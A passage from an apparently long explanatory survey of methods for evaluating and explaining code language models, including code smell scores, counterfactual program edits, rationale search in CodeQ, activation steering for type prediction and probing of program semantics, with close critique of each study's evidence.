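The graphs helped find better prompts for the two larger models, at least by this measure. They failed for GPT-Neo, which may have memorised too much of APPS. When the researchers changed a task from counting lowercase letters to counting uppercase letters, GPT-Neo wrote the same program, which counted lowercase letters. We learn more about the model from this small change in meaning than from its high BLEU score.

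### What makes a model write poor-quality code?

Code can pass its tests and still be hard to read or maintain. Programmers call signs of these problems code smells. Examples are a variable name that breaks the naming rules, or an `import` statement inside a function instead of at the top of the file. *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* (Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) studies what makes models more likely to produce code smells.

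Their outcome is the Propensity Smelly Score, which *How Propense Are Large Language Models at Producing Code Smells?* (2024) introduced with a dataset of 142,000 code smells from GitHub. A static analyser, a program that checks code without running it, marks the tokens that make up each smell. The score is the mean or median probability the model gives to those tokens, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a tendency to produce the smell. In an example from the 2024 paper, a badly formed name scores 0.6 and a comparison between two constants scores 0.206. Velasco and colleagues add a relative version, which rescales each probability relative to the lowest and highest values in a sample.

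One study compared four treatments: how the model picks tokens, the model's size, its architecture and the type of prompt. It adjusted for code properties such as length, number of identifiers and syntax tree height. It concludes that the prompt and the architecture have the strongest influence, and that better prompts can reduce the scores. As in the other studies, the prompt makes a difference, but the score used here makes the result harder to interpret.

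The score can be high for reasons unrelated to the smell. The tokens in `import json` may be easy to predict wherever the statement appears, but it is a smell only because it is inside a function. Predictable tokens can likewise hide what matters in concept scores for loops.

The way a model picks tokens can also change the score by arithmetic alone. Suppose a model gives one variable name a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and both names break the naming rules. If the model always picks the likelier name, the chosen token has a probability of 0.6. If it samples according to the probabilities, the chosen token's average probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Sampling lowers the score even though the model produces a badly formed name either way.

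The adjustment may also hide a real benefit if the researchers measured the length and structure of the generated code. A prompt that asks for simpler functions might reduce smells by making the code shorter. A more direct experiment would be to give a model the same tasks with each prompt or setting and count the smells the static analyser finds in the generated code.

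## Can edits to a program test understanding of a single concept?

A model can score well on loops even if it has learned only what loops usually look like. To test whether it understands how a construct works, a researcher can edit a program in a way that affects one concept, work out how a model that understands the concept should respond, and count how often the model responds differently. In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) built such a test, called CACP (Counterfactual Analysis for Programming Concept Predicates). Like most of the prompt studies, it evaluates only the model's finished code.

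### What is a concept predicate?

Hooda and colleagues define concepts by what happens when a program runs, whereas do_code defines them as categories of tokens. A concept predicate p is a statement about parts of a program, such as its variables or execution paths. A program x satisfies p if p is true in every possible execution of x. For example, p might be that `count` is never negative on line 5, or that the value assigned to `total` on line 2 can reach the `return` on line 6.

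An edited program must still solve the original task, which Hooda and colleagues check by running tests, and it must be valid code that resembles what developers write. The edit must also change as few predicates as possible. No edit can change exactly one, because making p false also makes "p and q" false for every other true statement q.

They use five edits:

| Edit | Example | Program pairs |
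|---|---|---|
| Negate a condition and swap the branches | `if x == y` becomes `if x != y` | 1,103 |
| Swap independent statements | `a = 0` and `b = []` trade places | 1,624 |
| Break a variable's definition and use | The second definition of `items` and all its later uses get a new, random name | 299 |
| Rename variables at random | `total` becomes `vaRuM` | 1,724 |
| Shuffle variable names | `total` and `key` trade names | 1,724 |

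The programs are reference solutions to Python problems from the HumanEval, MBPP and CodeContests benchmarks. For most edits, the model receives roughly the first 75% of the program and generates the rest. For the first edit, it receives everything up to the condition.

### One edit in full

Suppose the task is to return the larger of two numbers. The first two lines of each function below are the prompt, and the model writes the other three:

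```
Original               Edited, expected       Edited, failing

def larger(a, b):      def larger(a, b):      def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:              if a <= b:             if a <= b:
        return a               return b               return a
    else:                  else:                  else:
        return b               return a               return b
```

The edit turns `>` into `<=`, so a model that understands conditionals should swap the two return statements. A model that writes them in the usual order produces a function that returns the smaller number. StarCoder, an open code model, made this mistake on a function that finds the largest sum along a path through a triangle of numbers, writing the same branches in the same order before and after the edit.

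Let A(x) be 1 if the completed program passes all its tests and 0 if it fails any. The mutation effect of the edit that turns x into x′ is:

ME = |A(x′) − A(x)|

In this example, it is |0 − 1| = 1. Hooda and colleagues average this value over all problems except those the model fails in both versions.

When researchers compare buggy methods with fixed ones, or one clone with another, developers made the differences for their own reasons. In CACP, the researcher makes the edit and, as in the masking experiment, each program is its own control. Hooda and colleagues also had the models always choose the most likely token, so they could observe the effect on each program directly.

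Some of these edits are more demanding than others. Swapping independent statements leaves the correct completion unchanged, so a model that ignored statement order altogether would pass. A model that ignored the condition would fail the first edit, because that edit changes the correct completion. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) combines both kinds of change. The tests a model writes for a program should still pass after someone renames a variable, but the model should write different tests after someone changes what the program does.

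### How often do models fail?

Hooda and colleagues tested StarCoder, three sizes each of Llama 2 and Code Llama, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-4. The table gives the average mutation effect in percent, with the range for the ten models other than GPT-4:

| Edit | HumanEval and MBPP, ten models | HumanEval and MBPP, GPT-4 | CodeContests, ten models | CodeContests, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
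| Negate condition, swap branches | 16.1–25.2 | 6.0 | 26.4–32.5 | 14.9 |
| Swap independent statements | 4.8–13.5 | 1.6 | 5.5–13.2 | 5.1 |
| Break definition and use | 5.0–21.9 | 4.8 | 18.3–34.1 | 21.6 |
| Random names | 12.3–24.6 | 6.4 | 13.2–29.1 | 11.3 |
| Shuffled names | 15.1–29.1 | 7.2 | 15.6–25.4 | 16.5 |

Larger models generally did better. Hooda and colleagues describe GPT-4 as similar to the other models on CodeContests, but edits to conditionals affected it only about half as much. The results for broken definitions on HumanEval and MBPP are unreliable because only 22 programs allowed this edit.

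They conclude that current models lack understanding of control flow and data flow, but "lack" is too strong for most of these numbers. They discarded the problems that a model failed in both versions, so an effect of 20% means that the model solved both versions of 80% of the problems they kept.

The absolute value in the formula also counts improvements as failures. If an edit to 100 problems makes 10 correct answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, accuracy doesn't change, but the average effect is 20%. It is unclear how often this happened. The conference paper includes problems that a model solved either before or after the edit, while the table in the earlier preprint by Hooda and colleagues includes only those it solved before the edit. Yet the two tables give the same effects for the ten models they share.

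Edits that preserve a program's behavior can correct many of a model's wrong answers. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models on hardware designs. Renaming identifiers raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by 9.8 points, although 19.5% of its previously correct answers became wrong. Researchers should therefore report gains and losses separately.

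The difficulty of the task also affects the results. When Hooda and colleagues showed StarCoder less of each program, its accuracy fell from 60.1% to 32.8%, and the effect of random names rose by half, from 12.4% to 18.7%. A weaker model may therefore have a larger effect partly because it finds the tasks harder, although Hooda and colleagues consider the effect relatively stable and therefore a good measure of understanding.

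### Does the edit also make the code unusual?

A model might fail on an edited program because it doesn't understand the concept, or because the new code looks unfamiliar. Hooda and colleagues investigated this for conditionals by counting how often each comparison operator appears in StarCoder's training data:

| Common operator | Rarer opposite | How many times as common | Drop in correctness, common to rare | Drop in correctness, rare to common |
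|---|---|---|---|---|
| `==` | `!=` | 3.9 | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| `>` | `<=` | 3.8 | 16.9% | 1.5% |
| `<` | `>=` | 2.2 | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Replacing a common operator with a rare one hurt StarCoder's performance much more than the reverse. If StarCoder failed only because it didn't understand how conditions and branches fit together, the direction should hardly matter, because the model has to swap the branches either way. Unfamiliarity with the rarer operators therefore probably explains a good part of the failures. StarCoder may also have memorised some of the original solutions, in which case the edit removed the cue for recalling them.

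The definition of a concept predicate does not rule this problem out, because predicates describe what happens when a program runs, not how common its text is. An edit can change very few predicates and still produce code that developers rarely write.

Breaking a definition has a similar flaw. The new name is a random string of five characters, so some of the failures may come from the strange name rather than the broken link. Hooda and colleagues defend random names as common in minified (automatically compressed) code, but the models had to complete ordinary Python solutions, where such names are rare.

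Shuffled names, which are ordinary names in the wrong places, did more harm than random ones in 19 of the 22 comparisons, so strange spelling can't explain everything. The models seem to use names as clues to what variables contain, which is usually sensible because names in real code are informative. A failure after renaming therefore shows that a model relies on names, but not that it can't follow the code without them.

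Unnatural edits seem to be a widespread problem. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (2024), people judged only 58.8% of meaning-preserving edits to be natural and 19.3% to be unnatural, and disagreed about the rest. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair, tries to reduce the problem by changing only one name per program and choosing a replacement that suits the context.

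Another remedy would be a control edit that is equally unusual but doesn't test the concept. In the example, a researcher could rewrite `a > b` as `b < a`, which keeps the branches where they are. If the model assigns about the same low probability to both rewritten conditions but fails far more often when the branches have to swap, the difference is better evidence that it misunderstands conditionals.

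### Which small edit changes the model's decision?

Hooda and colleagues choose an edit and then see how the model responds. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) instead start with a model's decision and search for a small edit that reverses it.

The study examined models at Facebook that classify code changes, for instance by predicting whether a change will make the software slower. In its example, a developer replaces a call to `genStoreHandle` with one to `genHandle`, and the model predicts a slowdown. Replacing `genHandle` with `genSimple` reverses the prediction, so the developer knows where to look.

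Write M for the model's prediction, G for the correct answer, P for the original code and P′ for the edited code. A counterfactual explanation has to meet three conditions:

- M(P) ≠ M(P′): the edit changes the prediction.
- G(P) ≠ G(P′): the edit also changes the correct answer.
- P′ comes from the same distribution as P, so it looks like natural code.

Adversarial examples, which are edits designed to make a model err, meet the first condition but don't change the correct answer. The third condition excludes nonsensical edits, such as making the function return `await 5`. Such an edit might change the model's prediction, but that would reveal little about why the model predicted a slowdown.

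Cito and colleagues find natural edits by hiding tokens and using a masked language model to generate replacements. They start with single tokens and add more if no replacement reverses the classifier's decision. Because they don't know the correct answers, they can't enforce the second condition and rely on the classifier being accurate.

Three Facebook employees reviewed 30 predictions with these explanations. They found the explanations useful in 25 cases and correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26. An explanation that made no sense was often their best sign that the prediction was wrong. In another test, the explanations matched experts' reasons in 10 of 11 cases. But Cito and colleagues started with 30 cases and dropped those for which they found no explanation of at most five tokens. They also counted a match if any of up to five explanations overlapped with the expert's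 reason by at least half.

Cito and colleagues describe their method as local, and counting its explanations would not make it global. Suppose 70 of 100 explanations replace a function name. Function names might drive the model's decisions, but they might also be common, or easy for the masked model to replace. The search also keeps only edits that reverse a decision, so the count omits function names that could be replaced without effect. To support a general claim about function names, a researcher would have to fix the editing rule in advance, apply it to every program in a corpus, and compare the results with equally natural replacements of other tokens.

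### Do newer models still fail?

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, asked models to predict the output of short Python functions from a benchmark called CRUXEval. They rewrote the functions without changing their meaning, for instance by turning `for` loops into `while` loops or adding code that never runs. Separately, they renamed the variables with common names from real projects. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

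| | Original | Rewritten | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24 | 76.40 | 75.75 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20 | 87.92 | 93.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24 | 95.79 | 98.37 |

GPT-5.2 lost about 23 points after either edit, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. This difference may not reflect a large gap in understanding, because in another experiment GPT-5.2 scored only 76.17% on the original functions when the prompt told it to pay attention to types and exceptions. The new instruction lowered its score as much as an edit to the code did. GPT-5.2 may have memorised answers to the published benchmark and recalled them only when both the prompt and the program were familiar. Its drop after the edits is therefore poor evidence of a specific difficulty with loops or names.

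Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, used both kinds of edit in one experiment. They put a fault into a program, such as a loop that stops one step too early, and asked a model to find the faulty line. If it succeeded, they made further edits that didn't affect the program's behaviour and asked again. The ten models tested, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, missed the fault in 78% of these cases.

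The 78% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because Haroon and colleagues retested only the faults that a model had already found, and it may have found some of them by luck. The initial success rate was about 26%, averaged equally over the models, languages and fault types in their table. If each answer independently had that chance of success, a model would miss about 74% of the retested faults even without an edit. Real answers are surely more consistent, but only repeated attempts on the unedited programs would show how much of the 78% the edits caused.

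Their comparison of weaker and stronger edits is more convincing. When they applied an edit eight times instead of once, accuracy fell from 42.9% to 29.3% in Python and from 15.8% to 8.6% in Java. Luck on the first attempt can't explain this difference. Program length might, since extra comments and unused code make programs longer.

Shuffling the functions in Java programs reduced accuracy by 83%, but it also moved the faults. Of the faults that models found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. The models may therefore have failed because of where the faults ended up, rather than because they misunderstood function order.

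A coding agent uses tools to work on a whole project, and its failure after an edit may depend on the software around the model as much as on the model's grasp of a concept. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested four models with two agent programs on real software issues. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the models least affected by meaning-preserving edits with one agent program, and the most affected with the other.

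## Which parts of the input does a model rely on when it predicts a concept?

Editing a program shows how a code model responds to a change a researcher chose, but not which input tokens led to a particular prediction. CodeQ, a method from the research group behind do_code, looks for a rationale, which is a small set of input tokens that is enough for the model to make the same prediction. *On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations* (Palacio, Khati and colleagues, 2025) combines rationales from many programs into a global explanation, such as how much a model relies on indentation when it generates conditionals.

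### How does CodeQ find a rationale?

CodeQ takes its search procedure from *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021), which developed it for ordinary text. In one of that paper's examples, GPT-2 reads a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty. It needs only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality".

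The best rationale for a token wₜ is the smallest subset S of the earlier tokens that still makes wₜ the most likely prediction:

minimise |S| subject to argmax_w P(w | w_S) = wₜ

Trying every subset is impractical, because a context of 100 tokens has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Vafa and colleagues use a greedy search instead. It starts with no tokens. At each step, it tries adding each remaining token and keeps the one that raises the probability of wₜ the most. It stops when wₜ is the most likely prediction. Finding a ten-token rationale for a single predicted token in a context of 100 takes 955 evaluations of the model.

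In CodeQ's main example, the model predicts `else`, and the rationale includes `if`, a newline and `self`. With invented probabilities, the search might go like this:

| Step | Tokens the model sees | Probability of `else` | Is `else` the most likely token? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `if` | 0.10 | No |
| 2 | `if`, newline | 0.30 | No |
| 3 | `if`, newline, `self` | 0.40 | Yes |

Vafa and colleagues found that a greedy search usually comes close to the smallest rationale, though it can miss it. They gave GPT-2 short texts in which it had to complete a pair such as Japan and Tokyo, with an irrelevant sentence in between. On 40 texts for which they could find the smallest rationale, the greedy rationales were on average 1.2 times as long as the smallest, compared with 2.6 times for the best of six other methods, which ranked words by attention or gradients. Nearly every greedy rationale contained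 the relevant word, such as "Japan", but only 43% contained no words from the irrelevant sentence.

*Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020) and *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021) had already looked for sufficient parts of programs, but by removing code instead of adding it. They used delta debugging, a technique first developed to shrink bug reports for the Mozilla browser. It removes pieces of a program as long as the model's prediction stays the same, and stops when removing any single remaining piece would change the prediction. A greedy rationale can still contain unnecessary tokens, because a token added late can make an earlier one unnecessary. In the example, the newline and `self` might be enough without `if`.

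### How do rationales become a matrix of concepts?

CodeQ finds a rationale for each token the model generates and records the results for one snippet in a matrix, with source tokens on one axis and generated tokens on the other. It then replaces both sets of tokens with concepts. Code concepts come from the syntax tree, much as in ASTrust, and natural language concepts are parts of speech, such as nouns and conjunctions.

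The labels have three levels. A token's concept is its node type or part of speech. Its category is a broader class, such as conditionals or punctuation. Its group, which Palacio and colleagues call its modality, is either code or natural language.

In the `else` example, the rationale contains two `if` tokens, both ordinary English words in the prompt. Without the group label, a programmer would assume that an `if` in the rationale opens the conditional that `else` continues, and the explanation would look more sensible than it is.

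The generated `else` belongs to conditionals, so its rationale fills three cells in the column for that category:

| Source | Token | Entry under conditionals |
|---|---|---|
| Natural-language conjunction | `if` | 0.10 |
| Indentation | newline | 0.30 |
| Identifier | `self` | 0.40 |

Palacio and colleagues describe each entry only as an estimated probability for a source and a target. The table is based on the assumption that this is the probability of `else` after the source token is added to the rationale. If so, each entry also reflects the tokens added earlier. For example, `self` has the largest entry, but it raised the probability by only 0.10, while the newline raised it by 0.20.

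Other generated tokens in the same category add their values to the same cells. The mapping discards positions, so an `if` on the previous line counts the same as one 50 lines earlier. CodeQ then stacks the matrices for all snippets and summarises each cell, for instance with a mean, median or maximum, to produce a single matrix that serves as the global explanation.

### What did the model rely on?

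Palacio and colleagues applied CodeQ to a CodeParrot model with 110 million parameters, trained on about five million Python samples. It is a weak model, which solves only 3.8% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. They took Python methods from the Galeras collection and built four testbeds of 100 prompts each:

- the signature and part of the body;
- a description, the signature and part of the body;
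- a description and the signature;
- a description only.

They repeated each prompt 30 times, so their 12,000 sequences come from 400 prompts.

Errors, expressions, indentation, punctuation, identifiers and nouns were among the most frequent categories in the rationales. Conditionals, boolean values and assertions appeared less often. Palacio and colleagues conclude that the model may be prone to overinterpretation, which means making confident predictions from input that contains nothing meaningful. The term comes from work on image classifiers. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) looked for minimal sets of pixels that led a classifier to the same decision as the whole image.

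Like counts of counterfactual explanations, these frequencies are weak evidence on their own because they depend partly on how common each category is in the input. If conditionals make up 2% of the input but 6% of the rationales, the model relies on them three times as much as expected from their share of the input, but they would still look unimportant in a count.

The "errors" category is also misleading. Palacio and colleagues list it among the meaningless ones, but the parser labels plain-English descriptions as errors because they are not valid Python. The category can therefore include the task description, which is probably the most meaningful part of the prompt. When Palacio and colleagues labelled descriptions as natural language instead, the overall distribution hardly changed. Even so, text that the parser fails to parse may still be useful to the model.

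*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes a stronger claim about overinterpretation. It covers code search, code summarisation and duplicate bug report detection. With 80% of the input masked, BERT kept more than 90% of its performance, although a person could no longer understand the text. The models were trained on the masked data, so the result shows that the remaining fragments contain enough information to learn the task. A model trained on complete text might still use the meaningful words.

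The paper's statements about natural language seem to conflict. The abstract gives the particle "at" as an example of an input that strongly affects conditionals, while the results state that particles had minimal impact. The two statements may describe different testbeds, since the second refers to prompts without a description, which contain little English. In the testbed that combined a description with partial code, particles were rare, but most of their values were around 0.2, well above the typical value of about 0.01 for common categories. Palacio and colleagues attribute the weak influence of natural language to the model's training on source code, but the lack of descriptions in those prompts could also explain it.

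Predictions of loops, exceptions and object-oriented code often relied on input from the same category. The first version of the paper attributes this to the mapping, which can put a generated token and its rationale in the same category. A later version treats it as part of the model's reasoning strategy. It concludes that as the prompt changes, models shift from relying on the same category to relying on natural-language cues. The first explanation is more cautious. Some of the shift would also occur because a prompt with a description has more English words to choose from.

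The later version also reports that the median value rises from below 0.012 for tokens to about 0.07 for categories, which Palacio and colleagues interpret as a sixfold increase in signal strength. However, a different way of averaging could produce the same increase. If nine values are 0.01 and one is 0.60, the median is 0.01 but the mean is 0.069. The values in the first version are skewed in this way: most are near 0.01, but the means are around 0.06. A larger value for a category therefore doesn't necessarily mean that grouping the tokens revealed anything new.

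CodeQ can also explain test generation, where a model reads a Java class and writes a test for one of its methods. The concepts are then parts of the class, such as the method under test, the constructor and the fields. In the first version of the paper, Palacio and colleagues analyse whole testbeds only for code completion and use test generation only in their user study.

### Do programmers find the explanations useful?

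For the user study, Palacio and colleagues contacted 86 people, of whom 43 finished the survey, and kept 37 responses. About 61% of the respondents were developers and the rest were researchers. They saw five Python completions and five Java tests, and marked the tokens they thought had led to a given prediction. They then rated CodeQ's explanations of the same predictions.

| | Code completion | Test generation |
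|---|---|---|
| Found the explanations informative | 78% | 79% |
| Found the diagrams easy to read | 52% | 59% |
| Found the explanations mostly reliable | 54% | 68% |
| Agreed with the rationales | 53.6% | 62% |
| Jaccard similarity between CodeQ's tokens and their own | 0.074 | 0.306 |

A similarity of 0.074 is very low, the score of two sets of 14 and 15 tokens with only two in common. Yet more than half of the participants agreed with the rationales for code completion once they saw them. People seem willing to accept an explanation they would not have given themselves, so their approval is little evidence that the explanation is correct.

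Palacio and colleagues conclude from the low similarity that the model reasons differently from people. This may be true, but the similarity could also be low because CodeQ doesn't identify the model's reasons accurately. The similarity also depends on the rationale's length. If a participant marks three tokens and the rationale contains those three and 17 others, the similarity is only 0.15. Vafa and colleagues obtained 0.25 on English stories, using human rationales that a second person had tested by trying to guess the missing word from them. This is a better standard because the human rationale must also be sufficient to predict the word.

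Another approach is to ask a language model which parts of the input matter. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* includes this as a baseline, prompting the model to divide a total score of 1 among the features. The scores may resemble a human annotator's judgement, but they are not evidence of what caused the prediction, because this approach doesn't change the input of the model under study.

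In the CodeQ survey, 81% of respondents thought the method would be useful for inferring causal relationships between a model's input and output. The survey did not explain how CodeQ works internally, so this result measures respondents' impressions of the explanations and not whether they are causal, which depends on the search.

### Is removing tokens a causal test?

Removing tokens is an intervention, and confounding is no more of a concern than for edits to programs or prompts. However, the model may respond strangely to a fragment because it was trained on complete text.

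Vafa and colleagues report that when GPT-2 is given only the word "the", in any position but the first, its top prediction for the next word is another "the". A greedy search on such a model might choose tokens because they trigger odd behaviour, even if they don't affect its prediction when it is given the whole text.

The remedy in both papers is to fine-tune the model on text with randomly missing words, until it gives sensible predictions from incomplete input. Vafa and colleagues call such a model compatible. Palacio and colleagues fine-tuned CodeParrot for 60,000 steps on its original training data, with a word dropout rate of 0.5. If this means they removed each token with a probability of one half, a context of 100 tokens would nearly always keep between 35 and 65. But the search starts with a single token, which is why Vafa and colleagues varied the lengths of the fragments they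 trained on.

Fine-tuning a model on fragments also produces a different model, so the explanation is no longer about the original one. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point this out in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They still recommend the training, because a model never trained on fragments responds to them in ways that depend partly on accidents such as its random starting weights.

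In Hase and colleagues' experiments on text classifiers, the training changed the explanations far more than the accuracy on complete texts, which fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. On one dataset, a random search could find fragments that made the ordinary models 1.5 points more confident than the full text did. After the training, the best fragments it found left the models 15.4 points less confident than the full text did. Hase and colleagues conclude that fragments that push a model's confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the fragments are unfamiliar to the model. Rationales from an ordinary model may therefore look more convincing than they should.

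In CodeQ, the fine-tuned model also generates the code, so the rationales explain the output under study. But they may not apply to the released CodeParrot model that developers use. Even if both models generated the same code from complete prompts, they could rely on different tokens. Because CodeQ requires fine-tuning, it also can't be used on commercial models that researchers can only query.

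A possible alternative is to treat a missing token as unknown and average over everything it could have been. For a three-token sequence with the second token missing, the probability of the third is:

P(w₃ | w₁) = Σₖ P(w₃ | w₁, w₂ = k) · P(w₂ = k | w₁)

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores prompt tokens by leaving one position open at a time and summing over the tokens that could fill it. This avoids fragments because the prompt keeps its length, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of missing tokens. With a vocabulary of 10,000, two missing tokens already give 100 million combinations. A token can also receive a low score even if the model would fail without it. In `for k in items`, for example, the other tokens make `in` almost certain, so leaving it open changes little.

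### How does a rationale differ from a treatment effect?

CodeQ identifies which parts of the input were enough for a prediction, while a treatment effect measures how much the outcome changes when a property of the input changes. The same token can therefore look important by one method and unimportant by the other. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set of features as sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the prediction close to the original, and as necessary if removing it moves the prediction close to the baseline, which is the average prediction when all the features are unknown.

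Suppose a prompt contains `if` twice, once in the description and once in the code:

| Input | Probability of `else` | Is `else` the most likely token? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.60 | Yes |
| Only the first `if` and a newline | 0.45 | Yes |
| Everything except the first `if` | 0.60 | Yes |

The first `if` belongs to a rationale, but removing it has no effect because the second `if` is still there. We would therefore call it important based on the rationale but irrelevant based on the effect of deleting it.

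A prediction can also have several rationales. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a review in which either "Tastes" and "good" or "Tastes" and "refreshing" is enough for a positive rating. The method in *What made you do this?* (2018) returns several sufficient subsets, but they cannot overlap, so it would return only one of these pairs. CodeQ's greedy search returns only one rationale per prediction. If two categories are equally useful to the model and the search tends to pick the same one, the global matrix will show the model's reliance on that category but not on the other.

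do_code measures how well a model predicts the code a developer wrote, while CodeQ explains the code the model generated, whether or not it is correct. A model may rely on indentation just as heavily when it generates a wrong `else` as when it generates a correct one. Frequent use of indentation therefore doesn't show that indentation improves the model's predictions, or that the model would do better if it relied on something else.

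Researchers could test whether a model needs the categories that appear in its rationales by removing one category at a time, such as conditionals, from every program in a corpus. They would remove equally many other tokens from a control copy and compare how well the model predicts the developers' remaining code in each version. If removing the categories that appear most often in rationales, relative to their share of the input, also worsens predictions most, a matrix of rationales would be a reasonable guide to what the model needs.

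## What do interventions inside the network add?

The methods described so far treat a code model as a black box. With access to the model's weights, researchers can also pause the computation partway, change some of the intermediate values and let it continue. If the output changes, their edit must be the cause, because the input program and the weights stayed the same.

Nearly all current code models are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Some additions come from attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and the rest from feed-forward neurons, which work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's numbers into probabilities for the next one. What researchers can learn from these activations depends on what they do with them:

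| What researchers do | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|
| Read activations with probes, clusters or attention maps | The activations contain the information |
| Add to an activation or amplify it | This change is enough to alter the output |
| Set an activation to zero or block it | The output depends on it, for the inputs tried |
| Copy an activation from a run on another program | It carries a difference between the two programs that affects the output |

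### Can steering correct a wrong type?

Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, added to activations to find out why models mispredict types. Python and TypeScript let programmers state a variable's type, as in `s: str`, or leave it out, and the model's task was to fill in a missing type. A model might infer the type from how the program uses the variable, or simply guess from the name, for instance that `n` is an integer. The method has five steps:

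1. Take a real program for which the model predicts the right type.
2. Rename variables or types, or delete other type annotations, until the model gets the type wrong. The right answer stays the same throughout. In one 70-line file, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`.
3. Run the model on both versions and save the residual stream at the last token before the type.
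4. Subtract the edited program's activations from the original's, and average the differences over many pairs. The result is the steering vector.
5. Add the vector at the same position when the model reads other edited programs that it gets wrong.

For N pairs, with A(p⁺) for the activations on an original program and A(p⁻) for those on its edited version, the steering vector at a given layer is:

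v = (1/N) · Σ [A(pᵢ⁺) − A(pᵢ⁻)]

If activations had only two numbers and two pairs gave differences of (2, 0) and (1, 2), the vector would be their average, (1.5, 1). Adding it to a new program's activations of (0.5, 1) would give (2, 2), and the model would continue from those values.

The table gives the percentage of errors corrected in two sizes of the StarCoderBase model. The first number is for the steering vector and the second for a random vector, which served as a control:

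| Edits | Python, 1B | TypeScript, 1B | Python, 7B | TypeScript, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename types | 90 / 10 | 75 / 11 | 84 / 7 | 69 / 7 |
| Remove annotations | 48 / 20 | 41 / 31 | 49 / 11 | 39 / 18 |
| Rename variables | 24 / 17 | 29 / 26 | 20 / 11 | 26 / 9 |
| All edits | 36 / 16 | 51 / 11 | 50 / 10 | 40 / 4 |

Random vectors probably work at all because the editing stops at the first wrong answer. The model therefore gets many of the test programs only barely wrong, and adding almost any vector may restore the correct answer on some of them.

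In the final version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) tested five models from four families. On TypeScript, steering corrected 50% to 60% of the errors caused by all edits combined, and up to 80% of those caused by renamed types. Steering almost always helped more than putting two examples of the task in the prompt. They conclude that the models have learned a robust mechanism for predicting types, which misleading programs fail to activate.

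The evidence for this is good when the edits rename types but much weaker when they rename variables, the edit that best separates inference from guessing by name. For the smaller StarCoderBase model on TypeScript, the steering vector corrected 29% of these errors and the random vector 26%. With 539 test programs, that gap could easily be chance.

The vector also contains every other difference between the original and edited programs, including the model's response to odd names such as `__tmp0`. Adding it may cancel that response without activating a dormant mechanism. Researchers could test this by computing a second vector from edited programs that the model still gets right. If that vector corrected just as many errors, the dormant-mechanism explanation would lose much of its support.

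Lucchetti and Guha also argue that Python and TypeScript share the mechanism, because a vector computed from one language works nearly as well on the other. In the 2024 results, this holds for renamed types, where the TypeScript vector corrected 85% of the smaller model's Python errors and the Python vector corrected 90%. With all edits combined, the TypeScript vector corrected only 27% of the Python errors, against 36% for the Python vector. For TypeScript errors, the Python vector corrected 34%, against 51% for the TypeScript vector. So part of the vector's effect seems to depend on the language.

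Steering also worked less well where more of the model's original answers passed the type checker, with a correlation of −0.69 across models, languages and edits. Many of these answers were vague types, such as `any`, or `dict` where the developer had written `Config`. As in the masking experiment, a valid answer could count as an error because it differed from the developer's choice.

A steering vector can even override an explicit request. In *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026) used the same kind of vector to push three code models towards particular programming languages and libraries, and the vectors often still had an effect when the prompt asked for the opposite choice. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence about how a model normally decides, since it can work against an instruction that would normally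 determine the choice.

### Is the meaning in the model or in the probe?

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) asked whether a model's activations contain information about what a program does when it runs. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. The programs used only five commands, with no loops or conditionals.

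In the training text, five pairs of grids came before each program, and each pair showed the start and end of one run. The model had to learn to write a program that turned every starting grid into its final grid. The text did not include the grids in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs for new tasks were correct.

Jin and Rinard looked for the missing steps using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. After each command the model wrote, the probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The most powerful probe reached an average accuracy of 82.3%.

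This doesn't establish that the model keeps track of the robot, because the activations might contain only a list of the commands so far, and the probe might have learned what the commands do during its own training. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands, ran the same programs under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict the new positions and directions from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should do as well as the old ones.

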